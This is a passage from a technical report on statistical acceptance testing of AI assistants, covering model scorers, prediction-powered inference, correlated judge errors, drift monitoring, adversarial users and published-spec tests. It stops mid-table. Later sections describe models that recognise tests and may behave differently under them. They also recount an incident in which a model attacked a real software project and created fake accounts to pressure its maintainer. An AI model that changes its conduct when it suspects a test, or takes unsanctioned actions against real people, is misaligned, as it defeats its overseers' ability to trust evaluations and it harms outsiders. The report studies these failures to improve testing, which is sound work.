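In the lenient example, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 0.40, so the scorer helps. With a limit of 1% and a true failure rate of 0.2%, the left side is still 0.77 but the right side is about 12. Even a scorer with no false alarms would then have to catch more than 96% of failures to be worth using.

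### A limit of 1%

Suppose people label 200 acceptable and 20 unacceptable recommendations, and the scorer flags 2% of the acceptable ones and 90% of the unacceptable ones, which are its true rates. The scorer then labels 10,000 more recommendations. The flagged rate at the limit is 2.88%, and subtracting the margin of 1.64 points gives a cut-off of about 1.2%. A flawless assistant would fail, because the scorer would flag 2% of its recommendations.

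Nearly all of the margin comes from uncertainty in the FPR. Two hundred acceptable outputs yield about four false alarms, too few to distinguish an FPR of 2% from one of 3%, and that one-point difference is as large as the limit. Labelling 200 unacceptable outputs instead of 20 would hardly move the cut-off, and machine-scoring an unlimited number of outputs would raise it only to 1.26%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related method. When failures are rare, an error in the FPR distorts the result more than an equal error in the TPR, and at a failure rate of 1% it does so by a factor of 99.

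Labelling more acceptable outputs does help:

| Acceptable outputs labelled by people | Cut-off if the estimates are right | Chance that a flawless system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 59% |
| 2,000 | 2.3% | 80% |
| 4,400 | 2.4% | 95% |

The 12% in the first row comes from calibration samples that happen to contain too many false alarms, which raises the cut-off. A flawless system would always pass the zero-failure plan, which requires 299 human labels and no model scorer. A system with a 0.2% failure rate has a 93% chance of passing the 773-case plan. The scorer-based test would need human labels on about 8,800 acceptable outputs to match that chance.

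The 20 unacceptable outputs are also hard to find. If the assistant fails 1% of the time, people have to read about 2,000 recommendations to find 20 failures, and if it fails 0.05% of the time, about 40,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty with generated computer code, where labelling directly sampled outputs found no failures for most targets.

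A provider can collect failures faster from an older version, from deliberately difficult claims, or from outputs that the scorer has already flagged. Each shortcut can bias the estimated TPR. If every labelled failure comes from flagged outputs, the scorer will appear to catch 100% of failures. Failures from an older version may be cruder than the current version's, and so easier to catch.

### Whether the guarantee holds for rare failures

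Feng and colleagues promise "finite-sample" control of the consumer's risk. Their theorem limits the risk to 5% plus a remainder that shrinks with the square root of each sample size and is multiplied by an unspecified constant. With 20 labelled failures, one over the square root is 0.22 before multiplying by the constant, more than four times the 5%. The theorem therefore shows that the limit on the risk approaches 5% as the samples grow, but it doesn't guarantee a risk of at most 5% for any particular test.

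The normal approximation can be too cautious or too lenient. In the strict example it is too cautious, and a system at the limit would pass only about 2% of the time, because a calibration sample that overstates the FPR also widens the margin. It can be too lenient if the scorer never raises a false alarm, has a true TPR of 80%, and is calibrated on only five failures. There is a 33% chance that the scorer catches all five. The formula then gives a TPR of exactly 100%, with no uncertainty, and the cut-off is too high. Averaged over all calibration samples, a system at the 1% limit passes about 22% of the time.

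Such estimates can be unstable. In the paper's own examples, which use 25 labelled tweets each, the same scorer had an estimated FPR of 0% in one sample and 53% in another. In the second case, the tester expected a flagged rate of 67% at the 30% error limit and observed about 45%, so a classifier that was wrong on 41% of tweets passed the test.

The experiments do not establish whether the tests are reliable under strict limits. On the real datasets, the systems' failure rates were fixed and only the limit varied, so there was a real risk of wrong acceptance only when the limit was near those rates. The simulations tested a limit of 25%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be less precise when failures are rare or the calibration set is tiny, and suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds in those cases.

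That suggestion makes the test valid but harder to pass. One way to apply it is to divide the 5% risk equally among exact bounds on the flagged rate, the TPR and the FPR. With the strict example's calibration results, the test could then show only that a flawless assistant's failure rate was below about 2.8%. A criterion that relies on a model scorer should specify both the scorer and the statistical method in advance. Trying several scorers on the calibration labels and keeping the one that looks best raises the consumer's risk, so Feng and colleagues require a separate set of labels for choosing the scorer.

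### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach, prediction-powered inference (PPI), corrects the scorer's flagged rate without estimating the TPR or FPR. It subtracts the human rejection rate from the scorer's flagged rate on a small sample scored by both, then subtracts that difference from the flagged rate on the large sample. Suppose the scorer flags 2.5% of 10,000 recommendations. On another 1,000, chosen at random, it flags 26 and people reject 6, a difference of 2 percentage points. The estimated failure rate is 2.5% − 2%, or 0.5%.

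The estimate is correct on average however bad the scorer is, as long as both samples come from the same population, but a bad scorer makes it noisy. A refinement called PPI++ therefore adds a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (machine rate on the large sample − machine rate on the small one)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it leaves out the machine's scores. The tester chooses the λ that gives the least variation.

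Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction, long used in medicine to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the flagged-rate equation for p:

p = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction for model scorers, whose raw scores are biased and usually come without a confidence interval. Chen and colleagues prove that estimates from prediction-powered inference (PPI) vary less than Rogan–Gladen estimates in large samples. They also prove that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be for pass-or-fail labels, unless the tester knows more about the scorer.

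Their formulas also show how much depends on the failure rate. The table gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, for the scorer with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, with 1,000 random human labels and unlimited machine scores:

| Method | Failure rate 25% | Failure rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.37 points | 0.22 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.69 points | 0.51 points |
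| PPI | 0.63 points | 0.45 points |
| PPI++ | 0.62 points | 0.20 points |

With 1,000 human labels, PPI++ gives an estimate about as precise as 4,900 human labels alone would give when the failure rate is 25%, but only about 1,190 when it is 0.5%. At the lower rate, the two simpler corrections do worse than using the human labels without the automated scorer.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the scorer is no more accurate at its task than the system under test, no correction that is right on average can save more than half of the human labels. In their experiments, savings were larger only where leading models scored much weaker ones. This limit will often apply to strict acceptance tests, because a system that deserves to pass at a 1% error threshold is right more than 99% of the time, and few scorers are that accurate.

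PPI can also fail badly when the human sample contains no failures. In the version of PPI++ that Feng and colleagues use for comparison, λ, the estimated failure rate and the margin of error are then all zero, so the system passes regardless of the limit or the number of human labels. With 100 human labels, a system at the 1% limit has a 37% chance of showing no failures in the human sample, so the consumer's risk is at least 37%.

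*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) mentions bootstrap methods as an alternative for small samples of human labels, but the bootstrap can't reveal failures that the sample doesn't contain. The tester still has to choose the sample size beforehand. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for this, which reduce to the classical ones when the scorer's labels carry no information.

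Shen and colleagues reduce the variation further by restricting the scorer's TPR and FPR to plausible ranges. On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, this lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%, or up to 30% when they estimated separate rates for outputs the scorer was more or less confident about. The restriction also introduces some bias, which doesn't disappear as the samples grow if the ranges are wrong. They use 75% ranges, so each should miss the true value about a quarter of the time. Accepting some bias for a smaller average error is sensible for a developer tracking progress between versions, but an acceptance criterion has to cap the risk of a wrong pass, which a smaller average error doesn't do.

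People could instead check everything the scorer flags, plus a random sample of what it doesn't. For an assistant with a failure rate of 0.2%, the scorer would flag about 218 of 10,000 recommendations, and people would confirm about 18 as failures. To show that the total failure rate is below 1%, they would then need to check roughly 500 unflagged recommendations and find no failures. That is about 720 human labels, only slightly fewer than the 773 in the plan without a scorer, but the developer gets about 18 real failures to study instead of one or two.

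### Errors that the scorer and the system share

A model scorer is most likely to miss a failure when it would have made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes by comparing several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more in their errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture, but accurate models from different companies also agreed more.

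Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as scorers, treating their answers as correct. The scorers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. They understated the accuracy of better models, because they marked correct answers as wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

The TPR therefore depends on both the scorer and the system being scored, and Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pair separately. Suppose that a provider measures a TPR of 90% on another model's failures, but the scorer catches only half of the failures of the provider's own assistant. With an FPR of 2%, the provider still expects a flagged rate of 2.88% at the limit. The assistant would produce that rate when its true failure rate was about 1.8%, almost twice what the criterion permits. The TPR may also fall as the assistant improves, if the developer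 fixes the obvious failures first and the subtle ones remain.

A panel of scorers helps less than its size suggests when the scorers tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Even a unanimous verdict therefore could not support a limit of 1% on a task like that. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were also correlated with those of a different type of automatic scorer, and that using more capable versions from the same vendors did not remove the correlation.

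A check that works differently is more likely to make different mistakes. For the benefits assistant, an ordinary program could compare the recorded income with the legal ceiling. It would not share a language model's tendency to misread a rule, but both could still rely on the same badly scanned payslip.

### Scorers that work in one subject and not in another

A scorer's accuracy can also change with the subject. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two models score two others on exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark. The table gives TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose flags carry no information:

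| Scorer | System tested | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 12B | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.53 |

In biology, Mistral Large's flags on Gemma 3 were so uninformative that the 95% interval included zero. Gemma 4 was also much worse at scoring Gemma 3, an older model from its own family, than at scoring Qwen. Errors shared within the family may contribute, but they can't fully explain the gap, because Mistral Large had the same difficulty.

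Labelling is expensive, so providers will want to calibrate a scorer once and reuse the result across systems. Fiedler found that this can be worse than no correction. In one severe case, a comparison that used one system's calibration for both ranked the less accurate system higher, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the truth. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by TPR − FPR, so a calibration mismatch causes a larger error when the scorer is weak. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each system, with its uncertainty, before trusting a corrected figure.

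The benefits office could run into this problem without changing either model. Suppose the scorer wrongly flags 2% of acceptable recommendations on typed claims and 6% on claims with handwritten documents, which make up 15% of all claims. Its overall FPR is 2.6%. If the testers deliberately include more difficult claims, so that half of the calibration sample has handwritten documents, they will measure an FPR of 4%. Leaving the margin aside, an assistant that fails 2.6% of the time would then appear to meet a limit of 1%. Weighting the two kinds of claim by their real shares corrects this, but the testers then need enough human labels of each kind to estimate the scorer's error rates on it.

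## Whether a passed test still holds in use

Even with fair sampling and accurate scoring, a passed test covers only one version of a system and claims from one period. The failure rate in use can be higher than in the test if the system or the claims change, if the provider kept submitting versions until one passed, if users look for failures, or if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

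### When a change requires a new test

A locked system stays the same until someone releases a new version. An adaptive system changes during use, for example by learning from caseworkers' corrections. Most assistants built on language models are neither, because several organisations update them separately. The benefits office can edit the standing instructions, the supplier can change the software that looks up regulations, and the model's developer can replace the model without renaming it. To lock its assistant, the office needs a contract that fixes the model version.

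Schweighofer and colleagues point out that a test result holds only for the exact parameters tested, so retraining a certified model invalidates the guarantee. Retraining can also overwrite what a network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An assistant retrained on this year's housing claims could get worse at disability claims.

Small changes to the instructions can also affect results. In experiments reported in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), additions to a prompt improved some measures and worsened others. The paper recommends rerunning the test suite before any prompt change, then giving the new version 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and withdrawing it if results get worse. For the benefits office, that would be about 70 to 130 claims over two days. Even if none failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be between 2% and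 4%. A trial release can therefore catch a breakdown, but it is too small to replace a test against a 1% limit.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. An acceptance criterion can be more specific and require a new test after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, after a relevant change in the law, and before the service opens to a new group of claimants. The provider of an assistant that keeps learning could freeze a copy at intervals, test it and release it only if it passes.

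A small update doesn't always need a full test. The office can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 unlabelled claims and have people check only the claims where the recommendations differ. Suppose 40 differ, and the new version is wrong and the old one right on 5 of them. At 97.5% confidence, the update makes at most about 0.12% of recommendations newly wrong. If the upper bound on the old version's failure rate was 0.8% at the same confidence, the new version's failure rate is below about 0.92%, with 95% confidence overall. This works only if the old bound still applies to current claims.

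### When the claims change

Schweighofer and colleagues give a limit on how much harm a change in the claims can do. If the correct answer to each claim stays the same, then

|new error − old error| ≤ d

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new populations give to any set of claims. In the earlier risk budget, claims in other languages rose from 5% to 15% and typed claims fell from 80% to 70%, so d was at least 10 percentage points. The failure rate rose by only 0.28 points.

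The limit is therefore too loose to prove that a system still conforms, but the mix of claims is easy to monitor because nobody has to score anything. When the mix shifts, Schweighofer and colleagues recommend checking performance on a recent labelled sample to see whether the shift is harmful. Monitoring the claims alone will miss a change in the law, which can make a recommendation wrong without changing the claim.

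Failure rates can change quickly once a model is in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. The rates often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation.

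### Monitoring that allows constant checking

Suppose caseworkers score a random sample of live recommendations and a manager checks the results every month. Each check adds another chance of error, as in a test that can stop early. If each monthly check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes methods that remain valid under constant checking.

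One way to avoid this is to treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. The stake starts at 1, doubles after each failure and is multiplied by 0.98/0.99 after each acceptable recommendation. (Wald's test would use the same multipliers to compare rates of 1% and 2%.) If the true rate is 1% or lower, the bets make no profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it. An alarm set at 20 goes off after an average of about 830 scored recommendations if the failure rate is 2%, 300 if it is 3%, and 130 if it is 5%.

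This monitor reacts slowly after a long good period. After 1,000 acceptable recommendations in a row, the stake is so small that it takes 19 failures in quick succession to raise an alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) notes that such tests can be converted into methods for detecting when a rate changes. Users judge these methods by the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change.

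The same paper proposes a monitor that compares live results with the original test. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on the live failure rate exceeds the test's upper bound plus a tolerance. If the test gave an upper bound of 0.8% and the tolerance is 0.2 percentage points, the alarm sounds only when there is strong evidence that the live rate is above 1%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on this rule.

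These methods are designed to limit false alarms, because an alarm may force the provider to take costly measures. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also limits the time to detection, but only under some conditions. A long period without alarms therefore does not prove conformity, particularly if caseworkers have scored few claims. To renew a certificate, the office still needs an upper bound below the limit.

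### Tightened inspection and older data

Factory inspection has simpler rules for a series of lots. Under ISO 2859-1, inspectors switch to a tightened plan when two out of five consecutive lots fail. They return to normal inspection after five lots in a row pass. If five lots fail under the tightened plan, they stop inspection until the supplier improves quality.

The office could treat each month's recommendations as a lot and let the service continue only while the results are acceptable. Suppose it normally allows up to three failures in 773 scored claims and tightens this to one. The chance of passing a given month then drops from 5% to 0.4% for an assistant with a failure rate at the 1% limit, and from 93% to 54% for a good assistant with a failure rate of 0.2%. The tightened plan therefore gives the provider a strong reason to fix the cause of the failures.

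The office could also combine the months and give older results less weight, as ISO proposes in ISO/DTR 24962. For example, each month's results could count for 80% as much as the next month's. If the failure rate rose from 0.5% to 2% two months ago, this weighting would give an estimate of about 1.0%, while weighting two years of data equally would give about 0.6%. The office has to choose the weights before it sees the results. Even last month's results may be irrelevant if the developer has since replaced the model.

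### Submitting versions until one passes

If ten versions are tested, instead of the 27 in the earlier example, and all are exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes at a 5% consumer's risk is still 40%. This can happen unintentionally, because developers normally change something after a failed test and try again. Even if none of the changes helps, a version will eventually pass by luck.

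When a provider tests several versions of a model and picks the one with the best score, that score tends to overstate how well the version performs. If ten versions with a true failure rate of 1% each handle 500 claims, they fail on five on average, but the best of the ten typically fails on about two. The provider can avoid this bias by choosing its best version on one set of claims and submitting only that version for a test on a different set.

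A register of attempts lets certifiers see how many tests came before a pass. The certifier records the version, the sampling plan and the scorer before releasing any claims, and counts abandoned tests as attempts. The register has to cover all certifiers, or a provider could use a different certifier for each new attempt. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, the provider runs the tests itself, so an authority would have to rely on the provider's records.

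Each attempt also needs a fresh sample, because a reused one has the same leakage problem as a fixed test set. But fresh samples do not reduce the 40%, which already assumes that every version gets a new sample. To reduce it, the certifier has to make each further attempt harder. One way is to allow half of the 5% risk on the first attempt and halve it again each time:

| Attempt | Consumer's risk allowed | Claims required without a failure (1% limit) |
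|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 368 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 437 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 505 |
| 4 | 0.3125% | 574 |

The total risk stays below 5% however often the provider tries, and each extra attempt requires only about 69 more claims than the last.

For a certified model that developers keep retraining, Schweighofer and colleagues suggest two other schemes. One is fixed-sequence testing, which tests each version at the full 5% risk of a wrong pass as long as all earlier versions passed. The risk of passing at least one bad version is still at most 5%, because no bad version can pass unless the first bad one does. But one failure ends the sequence, and no later version can be certified under it.

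The fallback procedure divides the 5% in advance, for example 1% to each of five planned versions. If a version passes, its allowance is added to the next version's. If the first two pass, the third has an allowance of 3%, but if the third then fails, the fourth gets only its own 1%. With a 1% limit on the failure rate and no failures allowed in the test, the fourth version would then need 459 claims, compared with 321 if the first three had passed.

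Dodge and Romig made no such correction for successive lots. A certifier might reasonably make none for scheduled updates if it is content to limit the risk to 5% for each release. The case for a correction is much stronger when a provider resubmits a model after a rejection, because the failed test is the reason for the new attempt.

### Users who search for failures

A test on randomly sampled requests doesn't account for users who choose their requests to make the system fail. If each try has a 0.1% chance of producing a failure and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. One person with a simple program can make that many tries and share the requests that cause failures.

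Directed search finds harmful answers much faster than random requests do. Suppose a system gives a harmful answer only when ten details of a request, each with two possible values, are all set correctly. A random request has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that answer. Someone who can tell from the response whether changing one detail helped can set the details one at a time, in about ten tries. The clues in real systems' responses are less clear, but software can exploit those too. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that finds ways around the safeguards of even the best-defended systems.

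A low failure rate on random claims is weak evidence that an assistant can resist attack. One assistant may fail unpredictably on 0.1% of claims, while another fails only when a certain unusual document is attached, which is also true of 0.1% of claims. An attacker can make the second one fail every time by attaching that document. A failure rate measured on a fixed list of attacks has the same weakness. In Paul and Nandy's trial, 16 of the 200 attacks worked, and a real attacker could repeat one of those 16.

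Attackers can also change the target population. If one claim in 100,000 contains a feature that misleads the assistant, a test of 5,990 random claims has a 94% chance of including none. If advice to add that feature then spreads online and 2% of claimants follow it, the failure rate will rise to at least 2% without any change to the assistant.

Conformity tests for safes specify the attacker's effort instead of estimating a failure rate. A safe rated TL-30 by the US testing company UL has withstood an attack with specified tools for 30 minutes of working time. A criterion for an AI system could likewise set the testers' skills, tools, access, time and number of queries, and reject the system after one confirmed success.

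A provider that wants a rate can count attackers instead of requests. Suppose 59 testers, drawn at random from a defined group of specialists, each spend a day on the system and none succeeds. The 95% upper bound on the share of such specialists who would succeed in a day is 5%. This bound doesn't cover people with more time or better tools, so the publication of a new attack method should trigger a new test.

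### Systems that recognise a test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. During a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Testing thousands more of these cars in the laboratory would have produced the same good results. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment attached.

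Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and may then behave differently in them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of 413 test interactions from records of 333 real ones. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of commercial models, the newest did best.

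These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly. Other research suggests the ability is widespread. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, attributes the ability more to training in following instructions than to model size.

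A model's recognition of a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 used readings of the model's internal activity to look for this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit records scored high enough to link recognition of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

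An incident in July 2026 shows that a model can also mistake reality for a test. During a UK AISI cybersecurity exercise with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In its written reasoning, the model described the maintainer as part of the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

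Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident at AISI in a simulation without internet access. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, the model, when asked separately, said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Asking a model how it should behave therefore cannot replace testing what it does.

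Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The later Anthropic models also recognised much more often that the exercise was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not determine how much of the apparent improvement would carry over to real use.

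A test can also overstate how often a model would misbehave in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful when it believes the consequences are real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation during real use.

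### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Suppose the benefits assistant fails on 0.1% of claims when it treats them as a test and on 5% when it treats them as real. It recognises 90% of test claims and mistakes 10% of real claims for tests. Its failure rates are then:

- in the test: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%
- in use: 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.51%

With a limit of 1%, the assistant should fail, but the zero-failure plan with 299 claims would pass it 17% of the time, and the plan with 3,100 claims and 22 permitted failures would pass it about 84% of the time. A larger sample reduces random error around 0.59%, so it makes the wrong verdict more likely. The confidence bound remains correct for claims like those in the test, but the assistant will handle different claims.

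### Partial checks

Testers can count how often a model states that it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam did this in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in a test that tried to get around the model's safeguards. A large difference would be a warning that the tests look artificial, but the report acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

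Some researchers try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that covert actions can become more common when experimenters remove the model's reasoning about being tested. An increase shows that the ordinary test result was too favourable, but it doesn't give the failure rate in use, because the intervention may have other effects on the model.

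A passed test is more likely to hold in use if the test resembles real use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had a new model write the next response. The new model showed signs of recognising a test about as often as it did in real traffic, and far less often than in ordinary safety tests. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time.

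Williams and colleagues' estimates of the rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the later figures. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for one kind of misbehaviour, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, such as tools that behaved differently. These errors are too large for a strict acceptance criterion, because no confidence bound based on the number of replayed conversations accounts for them. The study also left out conversations with file attachments, and attachments are a large part of a benefit claim.

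An audit of the live service is the closest equivalent to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. Caseworkers pick recommendations at random after the assistant has made them, so nothing in a claim can reveal whether it will be checked. In the example above, the live failure rate is 4.51%, so the betting monitor would raise an alarm after about 150 scored claims on average. The office's limit for critical failures is 0.05%, and live audits would need thousands of claims to establish a rate for these. Every failure they found would already have affected a claimant, unless caseworkers checked the recommendations before they took effect.

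## What can and cannot be certified about discretionary behaviour

If the benefits assistant recommends a grant for someone whose income is above the legal ceiling, testers can show that the recommendation is wrong. Its decision to refer a claim to a caseworker is harder to score. A referral takes staff time and delays the claimant's money, but it may catch a problem that the assistant would have missed. For many claims, including the one with the three-month-old proof of rent, experienced staff would disagree about whether to refer.

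*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives a medical example of the same difficulty. A user tells a chatbot that they feel tired and have trouble concentrating. The reply should be accurate, direct the user to an expert and avoid causing anxiety. The best reply depends on which of these aims comes first, and testers can't determine that order by sampling more conversations.

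To test such decisions, the office needs a substitute for the missing correct answer. It could set fixed prohibitions, define a range of acceptable responses, ask a panel of experts, compare the assistant with caseworkers, or check that irrelevant details don't change the outcome. This choice determines what a pass certifies.

### Prohibitions and permitted ranges

The simplest approach is to remove some of the discretion. The office could forbid the assistant to settle any claim that mentions an eviction notice. Testers would then draw 299 such claims at random. If the assistant referred them all, the testers could certify, at 95% confidence, that it breaks the rule on at most 1% of such claims. They could not certify anything about how it handles other claims, or whether the rule is a good one.

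A badly worded rule can penalise good behaviour. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested models against a rule in OpenAI's published guidelines about preventing imminent harm, which calls for a disclaimer and generic advice. When several models explained how to perform CPR, the language models acting as judges marked them as non-compliant, although CPR would prevent the harm. If that rule were an acceptance criterion, a model could improve its score by withholding the CPR instructions.

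A permitted range leaves more room for judgement. Before the test, experienced caseworkers decide which steps are acceptable for each claim. For the old proof of rent, they might accept asking for a newer one or referring the claim, but not granting it. A pass then certifies that no more than the permitted share of recommendations in the target population falls outside the ranges these caseworkers would set.

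The failure rate depends on how wide the ranges are. An assistant that picked one of the three steps at random would fail on two thirds of claims with one acceptable step, but on only one third of claims with two. If the provider persuades the caseworkers to accept a second step on doubtful claims, the failure rate falls without any change to the assistant. All steps within a range also count as equally good, so an assistant that always chose the worst acceptable step would have a failure rate of zero.

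### Tests against published specifications

Some AI developers publish specifications for how their models should behave, consisting partly of prohibitions and partly of permitted ranges described in prose. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should also report how closely their models follow these specifications.

OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific points in the company's Model Spec. A language model grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant if the median grade is 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Every model's rate would have been the same or higher if a median of 5 had also counted as compliant.

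Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations are not weighted by importance or by how often similar ones occur. The 11% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses that failed therefore does not give its failure rate for any target population. The scores are more useful for comparing models.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether each developer's models satisfied its own specification when the same model was the judge. Average scores were about 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. These figures don't estimate failure rates in use, because the 2,360 test prompts deliberately included many that were likely to cause violations. But if a model fails its developer's specification when it is also the judge, the developer needs to improve the model or rewrite the specification.

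In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs of values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. They had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair, then added versions in which the user leaned towards one of them, for a total of more than 410,000 scenarios.

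Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered scenarios that involved a choice between two values. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of these scores measured disagreement. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

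Three judge models then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. By majority vote, the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind were:

| Scenarios | All five models comply | None of the five complies |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and all of them fail, the requirement itself may be flawed. For example, a user might ask for information that could be risky but could also serve legitimate research. Answering breaks a safety principle, while refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions. A conformity test can't fairly count such a case against a system, because no response would pass. The benefits office could look for similar conflicts before testing by running several models on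 its referral rules and examining the claims they all fail on.

Zhang and colleagues also found the reverse, where very different answers all complied with the specification. When a user in danger asked how to build self-defence tools, every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, and others offered none.

### How many experts must object

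If nobody can write the acceptable steps down in advance, the office can ask people to judge each decision afterwards. Suppose five caseworkers independently review 1,000 of the assistant's decisions about whether to refer a claim. In this invented example, none of them objects to 700 of the decisions. One objects to 180, two to 70, three to 30, four to 15 and all five to 5. The failure rate depends on how many objections make a failure:

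| A decision fails if | Failures | Failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five object | 5 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| At least four object | 20 | 2% | 2.9% |
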